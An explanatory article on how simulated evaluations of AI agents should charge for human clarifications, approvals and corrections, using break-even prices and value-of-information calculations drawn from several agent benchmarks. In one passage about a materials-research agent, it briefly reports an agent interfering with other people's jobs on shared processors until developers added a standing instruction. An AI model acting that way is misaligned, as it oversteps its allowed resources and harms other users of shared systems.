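# How simulated experiments charge for human clarifications and approvals

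## Why a simulated human needs a price

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a shop's ordering system, to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents work alone, while others stop to ask a person something or to wait for permission before a step that would be hard to undo. Developers want to know which arrangement does better. Tests with paid participants are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the person with a simulated human, which is a second language model or a short script.

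The comparison is between two configurations of the same base model. The autonomous configuration is set up to finish the task with no human contact after the first request. In the gated configuration, a person must answer questions or approve steps before the model proceeds. A clarification is a question from the agent asking for information the request left out. An approval is a person's yes or no to a step or plan the agent has proposed. Human contact includes both, along with any other exchange that takes the person's attention.

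Answering an agent's question takes a real person's time and interrupts their other work. Because a simulated human has neither of these burdens, the agent can ask for help without penalty unless the experimenter includes one in the scoring.

### One experiment from start to finish

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks set in a simulated world of nine everyday apps, including Amazon and Spotify. The researchers started with tasks that included all the information the agent needed, such as an instruction to return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15. They shortened that instruction to "return the shirt I bought last week" and made sure the order history for that week included several shirts. They put the deleted detail in question-and-answer pairs that the simulated human could read but the agent could not.

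The agent then starts work. It can search the order history and message the user. A language model playing the user checks whether the message matches one of the stored pairs. If it does, the model gives the stored answer in natural wording. It answers any other question with a brush-off such as "Please decide it yourself". When the agent finishes, a program compares the apps' databases before and after, and the task counts as solved only if every expected change has happened and no unexpected one has. Approvals work the same way. For example, the researchers raise the price of an item, and the stored answer is the user's decision on whether to go ahead.

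One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was tested under three conditions to see how much the user mattered. With a simulated human who refused to reveal anything, it solved 12.8% of the tasks. With one who answered, it solved 41.8%, on a stricter count that also required it to have asked every necessary question. With all the stored answers in its instructions, it solved 78.1%. The first condition is close to running the agent autonomously, except that the agent could still waste steps on asking questions.

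*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using 500 reports of software faults. A language model shortened each report by removing detail. Each coding model then worked from the short report alone, from the short report with a simulated human who had the full one, and from the full report. In the second condition, the prompt required the model to ask questions. All six models fixed more faults with the simulated human than with the short report alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score. The researchers also counted the questions, which averaged about four per task for Claude Sonnet 4 and six for Qwen 3 Coder. They warned that this many might overwhelm a user, but they did not include the count in the score.

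### Why the task score alone favours asking

If a simulated experiment deducts nothing for questions, an agent that reasons correctly never lowers its expected score by asking one. A useful answer raises the score, and the agent can ignore a useless one.

The design of the tasks also favors the gated configuration, since the experimenter deletes details so that the agent will need them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed pieces of information from existing agent tasks and ran trials to find the versions in which agents always failed. Half of its 100 test cases from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas came from that group. A tool for asking the user raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 by 13.2 percentage points with one piece missing and by 41.9 points with two, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. The gated configuration's lead therefore depends partly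 on how much the experimenter chose to delete.

Models sometimes use answers poorly. In one of the LHAW benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash earned 2.8 points less partial credit with the tool for asking than without it. Qwen 3 Coder fixed 52.4% of faults in the runs where it had learned the file locations from the simulated human, compared with 55.4% in the others. But these losses come from how a model handles the conversation and don't reflect the burden on the person. An agent that asked forty questions and used the answers well would still come first. It would also come first in Microsoft's evaluation of Magentic-UI, a web agent built to work with people, because that evaluation didn't penalize consulting the simulated human either.

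### Every charge is an assumption, including zero

Running a simulated human takes money and time. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, approximates these with the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per turn and the number of actions per turn. Neither number measures how much an interruption would disrupt a real person's day.

The experimenter also can't ask the simulated human afterwards how much effort a contact took. In the user survey in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), participants rate the time and effort of answering the agent's clarifying questions as low, medium or high. A language model could fill in the same form, but its rating wouldn't reflect any effort. Any figure the experimenter enters for the cost of a contact therefore comes from outside the experiment, and leaving the cost out amounts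 to entering zero.

Pricing a person's time at zero can greatly understate the total cost. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) estimates a related cost, the time a user spends waiting while an agent works. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort setting averaged $1.24 in provider fees. Valuing the user's wait at the mean wage across all occupations raised the total to $4.62, so pricing that time at zero would have left out 73% of it. The estimate assumes that the user sits idle throughout, so it overstates the cost for anyone who does other work while waiting. It also leaves out queueing and the running time of tools, which lowers the estimate.

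### Net utility and the break-even price

The simplest repair is to subtract something for each contact:

net utility = R − p × n

Here R is the task reward, usually between 0 and 1, n is the number of human contacts in the task, and p is the price of one contact in units of reward. At a price of 0.05, twenty questions cancel the full reward for a solved task. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, score their agents this way and defend the linear penalty as a reasonable first approximation. It is a simplification because the tenth question lowers the score by as much as the first, while most people would mind the tenth more. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, also subtract a penalty, but they base it on how demanding the questions were instead of how many there were. Their price is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that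 demand, and they note that it differs between users and that nobody knows it in advance.

An unknown price need not stop the comparison. Write G for the gated configuration and A for the autonomous one. They have equal net utility when

R_G − p × n_G = R_A − p × n_A

and solving for p gives the break-even price:

p* = (R_G − R_A) / (n_G − n_A)

The autonomous configuration has no contacts, so n_A is zero and the bottom line is just the number of contacts in the gated one. Suppose the two score as follows:

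Gated: average reward 0.80 with 4 contacts. Autonomous: average reward 0.60 with none.  
p* = (0.80 − 0.60) / (4 − 0) = 0.05

The gated configuration wins at a price of 0.03, where its net utility is 0.68, but loses at 0.07, where its net utility falls to 0.52. If the extra contacts bring no extra reward, p* is zero or negative, and the gated configuration loses at every positive price.

The results of Pu and colleagues allow the same calculation on real data. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of the 100 MCP-Atlas cases. The model earned 39.3% of the available partial credit without a user and 62.6% with one, asking 186 questions over the 300 runs with a user, or 0.62 per run. The break-even price per question is 0.233 / 0.62, or about 0.38, so the autonomous configuration comes out ahead only if a user values one answer at more than a third of the whole task. This result strongly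 favors asking, but the tasks were chosen so that the missing detail often decided the outcome.

The researchers also report a gain per question of 0.13 for this agent, but that figure is not a price, because it is the gain in percentage points divided by all 186 questions. A price would be the gain divided by the average number of questions per run.

They then added notes to the prompt about how busy the user was, and the agent changed how often it asked. The table converts their counts into break-even prices relative to the version with no user.

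| Note about the user | Questions per run | Share of credit earned | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 0.41 | 56.0% | 0.40 |
| No note | 0.62 | 62.6% | 0.38 |
| Working on other things but available | 0.80 | 63.1% | 0.30 |
| Sitting in the session, waiting to answer | 0.89 | 64.9% | 0.29 |

At a price of 0.25 per question, every row has a higher net utility than the autonomous version, which scores 0.39. The agent with the waiting user asks the most questions but scores 0.43, below the 0.47 of the agent with no note. Going from no note to the waiting user adds 0.27 questions per run and only 2.3 points of credit, so the extra questions break even at a price of about 0.09. The break-even price depends on which two configurations are compared, and a gated design can look good against no contact while still asking many questions that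 a design that asks slightly less often would have skipped.

### What one question is worth

The break-even price is calculated from finished runs, but an agent in the middle of a task has to decide whether to ask a single question before it gets the answer. To decide, it needs the value of information, which is the expected gain in task reward from knowing an answer before acting.

Dong and colleagues compute it in steps. The agent first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and works out the expected reward of the best action it could take now. Then, for each answer the user might give, it revises the probabilities and finds the best action in that case. It averages those results, weighting each answer by how likely it is, and subtracts the reward it could expect without asking:

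value of information = (average over answers of the best expected reward after hearing the answer) − (best expected reward now)

The rule that follows is to ask only if the value of the information exceeds its price.

In the shirt example, the order history contains two shirts, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for returning the right one and 0 for the wrong one. If both are equally likely, acting now has an expected reward of 0.5. An answer raises it to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If earlier messages make one shirt 95% likely, the question is worth only 0.05. If asking deducts 0.1 from the reward, the agent should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. A question is worth nothing if its answer would not change what the agent does, however uncertain the agent is.

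Whether a question is worth its price depends on the stakes as well as the agent's uncertainty. Dong and colleagues set the same price per question in two tasks, but gave a reward of 1 for a correct guess in an animal game and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. In the diagnosis task, their agent kept asking for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

The rule is only as reliable as its probabilities, which the language model supplies itself in this method. They matched the outcomes reasonably well for animals and less well for diseases. The method also looks just one question ahead, so it can stop too early when two answers are useful only together. Finally, it can't be applied without a price. If an agent designed for free human contact loses once the experimenter charges for that contact, the reason may be that the agent was not given the price.

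The idea is much older than language models. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the decision theory behind it in 1961. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* framed it as a question about the most a firm bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its rivals' lowest bid. That maximum is the increase in the firm's expected profit from knowing the figure before it bids.

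In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to software that interrupts its user. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. At a low probability it did nothing, at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in the appointment, and in between it asked the user. Asking is best only in the middle range because a needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, but someone who does want the appointment would rather have it made than be asked about it. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), first presented in 1999, gives an explicit rule for email alerts, which is that the program should interrupt when the value of the alert exceeds the expected cost of the interruption, given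 what the user is probably doing. These systems had real users, and LookOut let them enter their own utilities, but when the human is simulated, the experimenter has to choose the numbers.

### Five ways to charge

A price per question deducts the same amount of reward for every question, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments. A question budget caps the number of questions in a task without penalizing any of them. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, allow their customer-service agents one, two or three. Effort weights penalize a confusing or needless question more than a short, useful one. A delay cost penalizes the time a task stays unfinished while the agent waits for a reply. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separate this from the cost of notifying the person and the cost of the answer itself. An approval fee applies to each yes or no that the agent has to wait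 for, even when the answer was never in doubt.

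## Deciding which human contacts are charged

Each of these charges needs a rule for what counts as a contact. Suppose the agent handling the shirt return writes to the customer: "Please confirm your email address. Which of the two shirts are you sending back, and do you want a refund or store credit?" This one message contains three requests. If the shop's rules require the email check before any return, the agent chose to make only two of them. If the agent then returns the wrong shirt, the customer has to write again to correct the mistake, which takes the customer's attention even though the agent asked nothing. An experimenter could justify counting anywhere from one to four contacts.

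### Messages or single questions

In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service experiment, a message that asks for anything optional uses one unit of the agent's budget, however many questions it contains. A rule like this rewards bundling several questions into one message.

A price per message has the same effect. At 0.05 per message, an agent that needs four facts pays 0.20 to ask for them separately and 0.05 to ask for them together. Extra questions in a message are free, so the agent has no reason to leave out the ones it probably doesn't need. It also has less reason to wait for one answer before choosing the next question. For example, if it first asked whether a customer wanted a refund and learned that they did, it could skip the question about a replacement size, but asking both at once avoids possibly paying for a second message.

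To measure bundling, Zhang and colleagues had a language model estimate how many single questions each message contained. The table gives averages per session over eight models and four kinds of task (retail, airline and telecom support, and online shopping). The last column shows requests that the company's rules require the agent to make, which don't use up the budget.

| Limit on optional messages | Optional messages | Single questions in them | Share of messages with several questions | Required requests |
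|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 5.39 | 52.5% | 3.44 |
| Three | 1.90 | 3.68 | 55.2% | 3.66 |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.85 | 57.7% | 3.65 |
| One | 0.84 | 1.74 | 64.1% | 3.70 |

More than half the messages held several questions even without a limit, so much of the bundling doesn't depend on one. A one-message limit raised the average only slightly, from 1.9 questions per message to 2.1, so it cut the number of messages by 70.4% and the number of individual questions by slightly less, 67.8%. In the shopping tasks, agents limited to one message still obtained 1.7 of the customer's unstated requirements per session, compared with 2.1 for agents with no limit.

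These agents only read about the limit in their instructions. An agent trained under a message limit would have many more chances to learn that it gains by sending long messages, and Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, chose what to count with that in mind. They trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on programming problems with ambiguous, contradictory or truncated descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played the user and could see the full description. With each reply it also reported how many distinct pieces of information the agent had requested, and the training procedure counted that number against the agent's question budget. Three questions count as three whether the agent sends them in one message or in three, so bundling them gains the agent nothing. The researchers set a separate limit of four turns per task on average, but no training batch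 averaged more than 3.33, so only the question count constrained the agent.

Counting single questions takes some judgment. In one transcript, the agent asks what the task is and then what it should do with the list of numbers. Rajput and Vogelstein record this as one question, despite the two question marks, because a single answer covers both parts. A language model doing this count will make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used one that returned zero or no count for 210 messages that did contain a request, and they counted each of those messages as one question.

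A charge per question also ignores something real, which is that a message interrupts the person however short it is. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, watched 12 people use Microsoft's web agent, and two of them said they would rather answer several questions in one interruption than have them spread out. Two people are thin evidence, but their preference fits the distinction that Wang and colleagues draw between the cost of notifying someone and the cost of the answer. An experimenter can charge for both:

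charge = a × messages + b × single questions

With a charge of 0.03 per message (a) and 0.01 per question (b), the total for three questions is 0.06 in one message and 0.12 in three. The agent still has a reason to group related questions, but each added question raises the total. Another option is to cap how much the agent can ask in one message. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) includes a logic task whose instructions limit how many of a person's attributes the model can ask about at once. Such a cap needs to be combined with a charge per message or a limit on the number of messages, because otherwise the agent can send more messages.

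### Optional questions or every request

The requests that Zhang and colleagues exempt come from the written policies of the simulated companies. An agent must check the customer's identity before changing an order, and must get an explicit yes before it books, cancels or modifies anything. On telecom tasks, the exemption also covers documented troubleshooting steps that customers do on their own devices. A message that mixes a required request with an optional one counts as optional, so the message about the shirts would use one unit of the budget.

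The exemption makes sense if the aim is to judge how well an agent chooses its questions. A scoring system shouldn't encourage an agent to break the rules by skipping an identity check to save budget. But the customer still has to answer required requests, so a total that leaves them out understates how much the customer did.

To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues rescored 91,500 recorded sessions under several definitions of cost. The table shows how much each limit saved compared with no limit. The surcharges in the table's third row are a form of effort weight.

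| What the experimenter charges for | Limit of one | Limit of two | Limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional messages | 70.4% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| Single optional questions | 67.8% | 47.1% | 31.7% |
| Optional messages with surcharges | 73.0% | 51.9% | 35.7% |
| The same, plus required requests | 37.7% | 26.5% | 17.3% |

The first three rows differ by a few points. Adding required requests roughly halves the saving, because the limit doesn't reduce them and they outnumber optional messages in an unrestricted session, 3.44 to 2.84. With surcharges, the charge for optional messages is 4.42 units in an unrestricted session and about 1.19 with a limit of one. Required requests, at one unit each, raise these totals to 7.86 and 4.89, so the limit still removes about three units, but from a much larger total.

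The one-unit charge is a choice. Optional messages cost about 1.56 units each including surcharges, while required ones carry no surcharge. If both kinds count as one unit each, the savings fall further, to about 28%, 19% and 11%.

Required requests rise slightly under a limit, from 3.44 to 3.70. Some of this increase may come from labeling, because when an agent drops the optional part of a mixed message, the rest is counted as exempt.

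The rescoring has two weaknesses. It applies new charges to old conversations, in which the agents worked under a rule that required requests were not charged. Agents charged for these requests might have combined an identity check with a confirmation, for example. The rescoring also depends on a language model to sort the requests. That model agreed with human labelers on 91.0% of a 100-case sample, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other (90.0%), but every disagreement was over whether the agent should be charged.

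The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-6-Astra sent 1.62 optional messages per session and about 11.74 exempt ones, so optional messages were only 12% of those the customer had to deal with. In the shopping tasks, which have no written policy, nearly every question counts as optional.

A smaller percentage saving does not necessarily change which configuration is better. The break-even price depends on the difference in contacts between two configurations, so contacts that both make cancel out. The limit of one lowers the average reward by 7.1 points, which gives a break-even price of 0.022 per unit when only optional messages count. Counting required requests too raises it only to 0.024.

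Required contacts don't cancel out when only one side has them. In the earlier example, a gated configuration scores 0.80 with four contacts and an autonomous one scores 0.60 with none, so the break-even price is 0.05. If those four contacts were all clarifications and the gated configuration also had to obtain four confirmations, the break-even price would fall to 0.20 / 8, or 0.025. Leaving out required requests matters little when comparing two gated designs that make the same number of them, but it can double the apparent value of human contact when comparing a gated design with an autonomous one. The no-question version in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle the comparison with an autonomous design, because it still made the required requests.

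### Final answers from the person

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts human involvement into clarification (answering the agent's questions), feedback (correcting or refining its output) and control (approving, vetoing or taking over an action). An experiment that charges only for clarifications makes feedback and control free.

The 2025 evaluation of Magentic-UI is an early example of how much this can leave out. Mozannar and colleagues used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. Working alone and using GPT-4o, the system answered 30.3% correctly. The researchers also tested it with a simulated human, played by GPT-4o, who had no tools but could read notes on each task, including a plan written by a person who had solved it. With this help, the system answered 51.9% correctly.

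The simulated human helped in three ways, and the scoring charged for none of them. It commented on the agent's plan before work began. It answered the agent's requests for help, which occurred in 10% of tasks and averaged 1.1 per task in those tasks. In the 18% of tasks where the agent produced no final answer, the simulated human gave one instead.

Those final answers could account for most of the improvement. If all of them were correct, the agent's own answers were right in only 33.9% of tasks, 3.6 points above the autonomous result. If some were wrong, more of the gain came from planning and help. The notes often contained the correct answer. The researchers adjusted the simulated human's instructions to stop it from revealing the answer, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave its own final answer.

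The break-even price depends on which contacts are charged. If only requests for help are charged, there are 0.11 contacts per task, and dividing the gain of 0.216 by that number gives a price of 1.96. No user would value one reply at almost twice the reward for a whole task, so on this count the gated configuration seems certain to win. Counting each final answer as another contact lowers the price to 0.74. If the simulated human also reviewed one plan per task, the price would fall to 0.17.

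Even that treats a final answer as no more work than a hint. The simulated human could read the answer in its notes, but a real person without them would have to do the task to find it. Mozannar and colleagues claim that human involvement narrows the gap to human performance "at a fraction of the cost" of people doing the tasks by hand. One way to test this is to assume that doing a task by hand costs 1 and that a reply or a plan review costs 0.1.

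| What the experimenter charges for | Human cost per task | Human cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to requests for help | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Replies and final answers | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Replies, final answers and one plan review per task | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| A person doing every task by hand | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The last row uses the 92% that people score on GAIA. The claim still holds, since 0.56 is less than 1.09, but the fraction is about a half, compared with about a fiftieth when only the replies are counted. The result depends on the assumption that reviewing a plan takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task. If it took about 37%, the saving per correct answer would vanish. The table also leaves out the model's fees and the time needed to find the wrong answers.

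Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That may be right about the benefit, but stepping in also takes the user's attention.

### Repairs and checking

Final answers and required confirmations add mostly to the gated configuration's total, so leaving them out favors it. Leaving out repairs can favor the autonomous configuration, because its user has to correct more mistakes that a question would have prevented. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) charges for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action, and adds a separate cost for any correction the user sends afterwards.

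The two shirts show how the charge for a correction changes the decision. Both shirts are equally likely, a question costs 0.1, and a wrong return can still be reversed at a cost of c to the customer:

Ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9  
Act first: 1 − 0.5 × c

Asking is better than acting first only if c, the charge for a correction, is above 0.2. If the experimenter leaves corrections uncharged, c is zero and acting first always scores higher, however irritating the mistake would be. In a question-answering test where simulated users could correct a wrong answer at little or no charge, the agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues often concluded that asking was no better than answering and waiting for the correction. The calculation changes if the mistake is permanent, because no correction can then restore the reward.

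Before correcting a mistake, someone has to find it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a simulation of how human effort grows with the size of a task, includes that work:

human effort = specification + (cost of checking × decisions) + (cost of correcting × uncaught errors)

Specification means explaining the decisions that are new to the agent. The checking term applies to every decision, so a run with 20 decisions carries 20 checking charges even if the agent asked nothing. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, likewise adds the cost of reviewing the agent's work to the expected cost of redoing it. If a reviewer rejects one result in five and each rejection takes two hours to fix, rework adds 0.4 hours per task. The formula omits the time people spend on planning, so it too leaves some human work uncharged.

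If people check the results of both configurations equally closely, the charge for checking cancels out, as it did for required requests. But two systems with similar scores may need different amounts of checking, and an experiment that charges only for questions would miss that difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems working alone were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%.

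*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, separates one-time corrections that permanently improve the system from the oversight that each run requires. For example, the developers added a standing instruction that stopped the agent from interfering with other people's jobs on shared processors. *MatHarness* treats only the oversight as a continuing burden, on the grounds that the number of permanent corrections per run shrinks toward zero as the runs add up. Thirty such corrections add three contacts per run over ten runs but only 0.3 over a hundred, so an experimenter who charges for set-up has to state how many tasks it is spread across. The experimenter also has to charge for setting up the autonomous configuration on the same terms.

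## Charging a fixed price per question

The simplest charge is a fixed price for each contact the experimenter counts, which is the p × n term in the net utility formula. This charge is linear, so the experimenter has to choose only one number, the price p.

### What a price of 0.05 means

The price per question is in units of task reward, so it means little unless the reader knows the size of the reward. A price of 0.05 cancels a reward of 1 after 20 questions, but a reward of 10 only after 200. *Web-Based Question Answering* (2012), which works out how many queries a program should send to a search engine, states the value of an answer as a multiple of the cost of one query. Stating the task reward as a multiple of the price per question would help in the same way, because a reader can judge whether a solved task is worth 20 of a person's answers more easily than whether 0.05 is a fair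 price.

Dong and colleagues combine two of their tasks in one test called Mixed 20 Questions. Half of the test is their animal game, worth 1, in which the agent picks from 100 animals. The other half is their diagnosis task, worth 10, in which the agent reads a real patient's messages to a doctor and picks from 15 diseases.

One example, with a price of 0.05 per question, shows the effect. In the animal game, the agent's estimate of a question's value fell from 0.26 at the start to 0.05 at the eighth question. It stopped there and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. In the diagnosis task, the agent was 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome by the ninth question, but because the reward was 10, it still valued a question at 0.70. It kept asking until the thirteenth question, when the value was down to 0.04, and by then it had dropped that incorrect diagnosis.

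### How the agent uses the price

In this test, the agent writes five candidate questions before each move. All are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so that it can list the possible answers. It subtracts the price from each question's estimated value, asks the question with the highest result, and starts again. If no question's estimated value exceeds the price, it stops asking and acts. The process also ends if the agent reaches a cap on the number of questions.

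To predict the answers in the animal game, a language model marks each remaining animal yes, no or maybe for the question under consideration. Ordinary program code does the subtraction, so the model doesn't have to weigh its estimates against the price.

Dong and colleagues also ran the agent on two other tasks. In the flight task, the agent sees five earlier choices by a user and predicts which of three new flights the user would pick. Each flight has eight features, such as price and number of stops, and the agent can ask which ones matter to the user. The shopping task uses WebShop, a simulated online store. The researchers cut details from the shopper's request, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". GPT-4o scores the purchase between 0 and 1.

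They compared the agent with four simpler rules:

- act at once without asking anything
- ask a fixed number of questions
- let the model ask whenever it feels it needs to
- ask until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold

The second and fourth rules need a setting, either a number of questions or a confidence level. For the price comparison, the researchers tried nine values and reported the best results at each price.

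### The winner at each price

The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Mixed 20 Questions, with the value-of-information agent against the best of the simpler rules.

| Price per question | Value-of-information agent | Best simpler rule | Score of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Ask five questions | 3.65 |
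| 0.10 | 1.38 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | Ask nothing | 0.00 |

The value-of-information agent performs best at the three lowest prices, and its lead grows to 1.36 at a price of 0.05. It does worse than a confidence threshold at 0.10 and worse than asking no questions at 0.20.

Dong and colleagues write that in this sweep their agent "matches or exceeds the strongest grid-searched baselines", and they call the pattern stable across prices. The last two rows contradict that. Elsewhere in the paper they report more carefully that the pattern holds in 18 of 20 conditions, but the abstract, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, still says that the method "consistently matches or exceeds" the best tuned alternatives.

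The agent adapts to the price better than a rule that ignores it, though not well enough to win at every price. The researchers picked the best simple rule for each price after seeing the scores, while their own agent needed no tuning. Someone who chose the five-question rule because it did well at a price of 0.05 would score −4.60 at 0.20, far below the agent's −0.96.

The more troubling result is that the agent scored lower than it would have by asking nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when the expected gain exceeds the price, so on average it does at least as well as it would by acting without asking. Unless the low score was bad luck, the agent overestimated how much its questions would help.

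With GPT-4.1, a simpler rule outscored the agent at each end of the price range. At 0.01 per question, always asking the maximum (20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis) scored 14.40 on Mixed 20 Questions, compared with the agent's 14.14. At 0.05, asking nothing scored 0.54 in the shopping task, compared with the agent's 0.52. Both gaps are small and could be treated as ties. On Mixed 20 Questions at 0.05, however, the agent beat every simpler rule, scoring 9.07 against 8.30 for the best of them. A price of 0.05 matters much more in the shopping task, where a purchase is worth at most 1, than in a diagnosis worth 10.

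### Recalculating the five-question rule

A rule that always asks five questions behaves the same at every price, so its scores should fall along a straight line. Its published scores are 3.65 at a price of 0.05, 0.90 at 0.10 and −4.60 at 0.20. The first step is a drop of 2.75 for a price increase of 0.05, which means 55 charged questions. The second is a drop of 5.50 for an increase of 0.10, which gives 55 again. Adding the charge back to any of the scores gives the reward before charges:

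3.65 + 55 × 0.05 = 6.40  
net utility = 6.4 − 55 × price  
break-even with asking nothing (score 0) = 6.4 / 55 = 0.116

These figures are calculated from the table, and Dong and colleagues don't report them. Asking five questions is better than asking none when the price per question is below about 0.116, and worse when it is above that. This threshold lies between two of the tested prices.

A rule of five questions per task incurs charges for 55 questions because each score covers eleven tasks. The paper's appendix lists accuracy and question counts separately for animals and diagnoses, and the scores there can be reproduced by combining ten animal games with one diagnosis. The maximum reward is then 20, with 10 from the animal games and 10 from the diagnosis, and the number of charged questions is 5 × (10 + 1) = 55.

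The same method reveals a probable error in the published table. The rule of asking until 50% confident scored 3.64 at a price of 0.05 and 2.28 at 0.10, which fits 5.0 − 27.2 × price. At 0.20 it should score about −0.44, but the table lists the five-question rule, at −4.60, as the second-best simpler rule. If −0.44 is right, the value-of-information agent came third at that price.

The appendix figures also differ from those in the main table for the same model at the same price. At a price of 0.05, the five-question rule scores 1.75 in the appendix instead of 3.65, and asking nothing scores 0.70 instead of 0. The value-of-information agent still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 1.36 to 0.26. With the appendix figures, asking five questions breaks even with asking none at a price of 0.069, so the 0.116 break-even price is only as reliable as the main table's figures.

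The appendix does make it possible to work out a break-even price for each half of the test. Five questions raised Gemini's accuracy from 1% to 16% on animals and from 6% to 29% on diagnoses:

Animals: 1 × (0.16 − 0.01) / 5 = 0.03  
Diagnoses: 10 × (0.29 − 0.06) / 5 = 0.46

At a price of 0.05 per question, asking five questions lowers the net reward in the animal game but raises it in the diagnosis task. The combined break-even price of 0.069 is not accurate for either task, and it depends on how many of each are run. With one animal game per diagnosis instead of ten, it would be 0.245. An experimenter who averages over tasks with different rewards should therefore also report the break-even price for each task.

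### Turning a price into an accuracy threshold

A fixed price can also determine how accurate an agent must be before it should stop asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works this out for a simulated robot arm that has just failed to pick up or place an object. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or it can first ask a person, played by a script, what went wrong.

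Their costs are in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot must then still make the correct one, for a total of 11. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If a is the probability that this diagnosis is right and p is the price of a question, the expected costs are:

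Act: a × 1 + (1 − a) × 11 = 11 − 10a  
Ask: p + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10a) + 0.05 × 11 = p + 3 − 1.5a

Setting the two equal gives the accuracy at which asking and acting cost the same:

a = (8 − p) / 8.5

Below that accuracy the robot should ask, and above it the robot should act.

| Price of a question | Ask if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Never ask |

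The 8 in the formula is the average amount a question saves a robot whose diagnosis is always wrong, because the reply has an 80% chance of preventing a mistake that costs 10. No robot should pay more than 8 for a question. A robot whose diagnosis is always right would lose an average of 0.5 by asking, even if questions were free, because one reply in twenty would mislead it.

The same equation gives a break-even price of p = 8 − 8.5a, where a is the accuracy. Pathak and Krishna measured an accuracy of about 0.32 for their two main models on grasp failures, in which the object slips out of the gripper, so the break-even price is about 5.3. They estimated the accuracy from only 25 episodes, so the true break-even price could be anywhere from 4.6 to 6.6.

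The break-even price depends on the simulated human as well as the robot. If the script always gave the right answer, a question would save 10 − 10a, and the break-even price would rise from 5.3 to 6.8. The wording of the reply has an even larger effect. The script normally names the cause in nearly the same words as the robot's list of options. When the researchers replaced these replies with observations a bystander might make, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-VL after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Because a wrong repair costs 10, this drop of 25 percentage points reduces the value of a question by 2.5, which is most of the default price of 3.

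### Agents that ignore the price

Pathak and Krishna then tested whether models respond to a price stated in their instructions. They told six open vision-language models the costs and set the price of a question at 1, 3, 6 or 10. A model with an accuracy near 0.32 should ask when the price is 1 or 3 and act when it is 6 or 10.

Price had little effect on how often any of the six models asked questions. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every price. Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when questions were cheap. InternVL3 reacted the most, but its rate only drifted from 97% to 77%. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% of cases under one wording of the prompt and 89% under another, and changing the price made no comparable difference. The paper says the models ignored a fourfold change in price, although the highest price was ten times the lowest.

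At a price of 10, Qwen2.5-VL asked constantly and did 4.6 to 6.3 units per episode worse than the best fixed policy. At a price of 1, Llama asked too rarely and lost up to 5.05 units per episode. Giving the models the threshold didn't solve the problem. One version of the prompt told them to ask whenever they judged their chance of being right to be below that threshold, but Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100% confidence every time, so it rarely asked.

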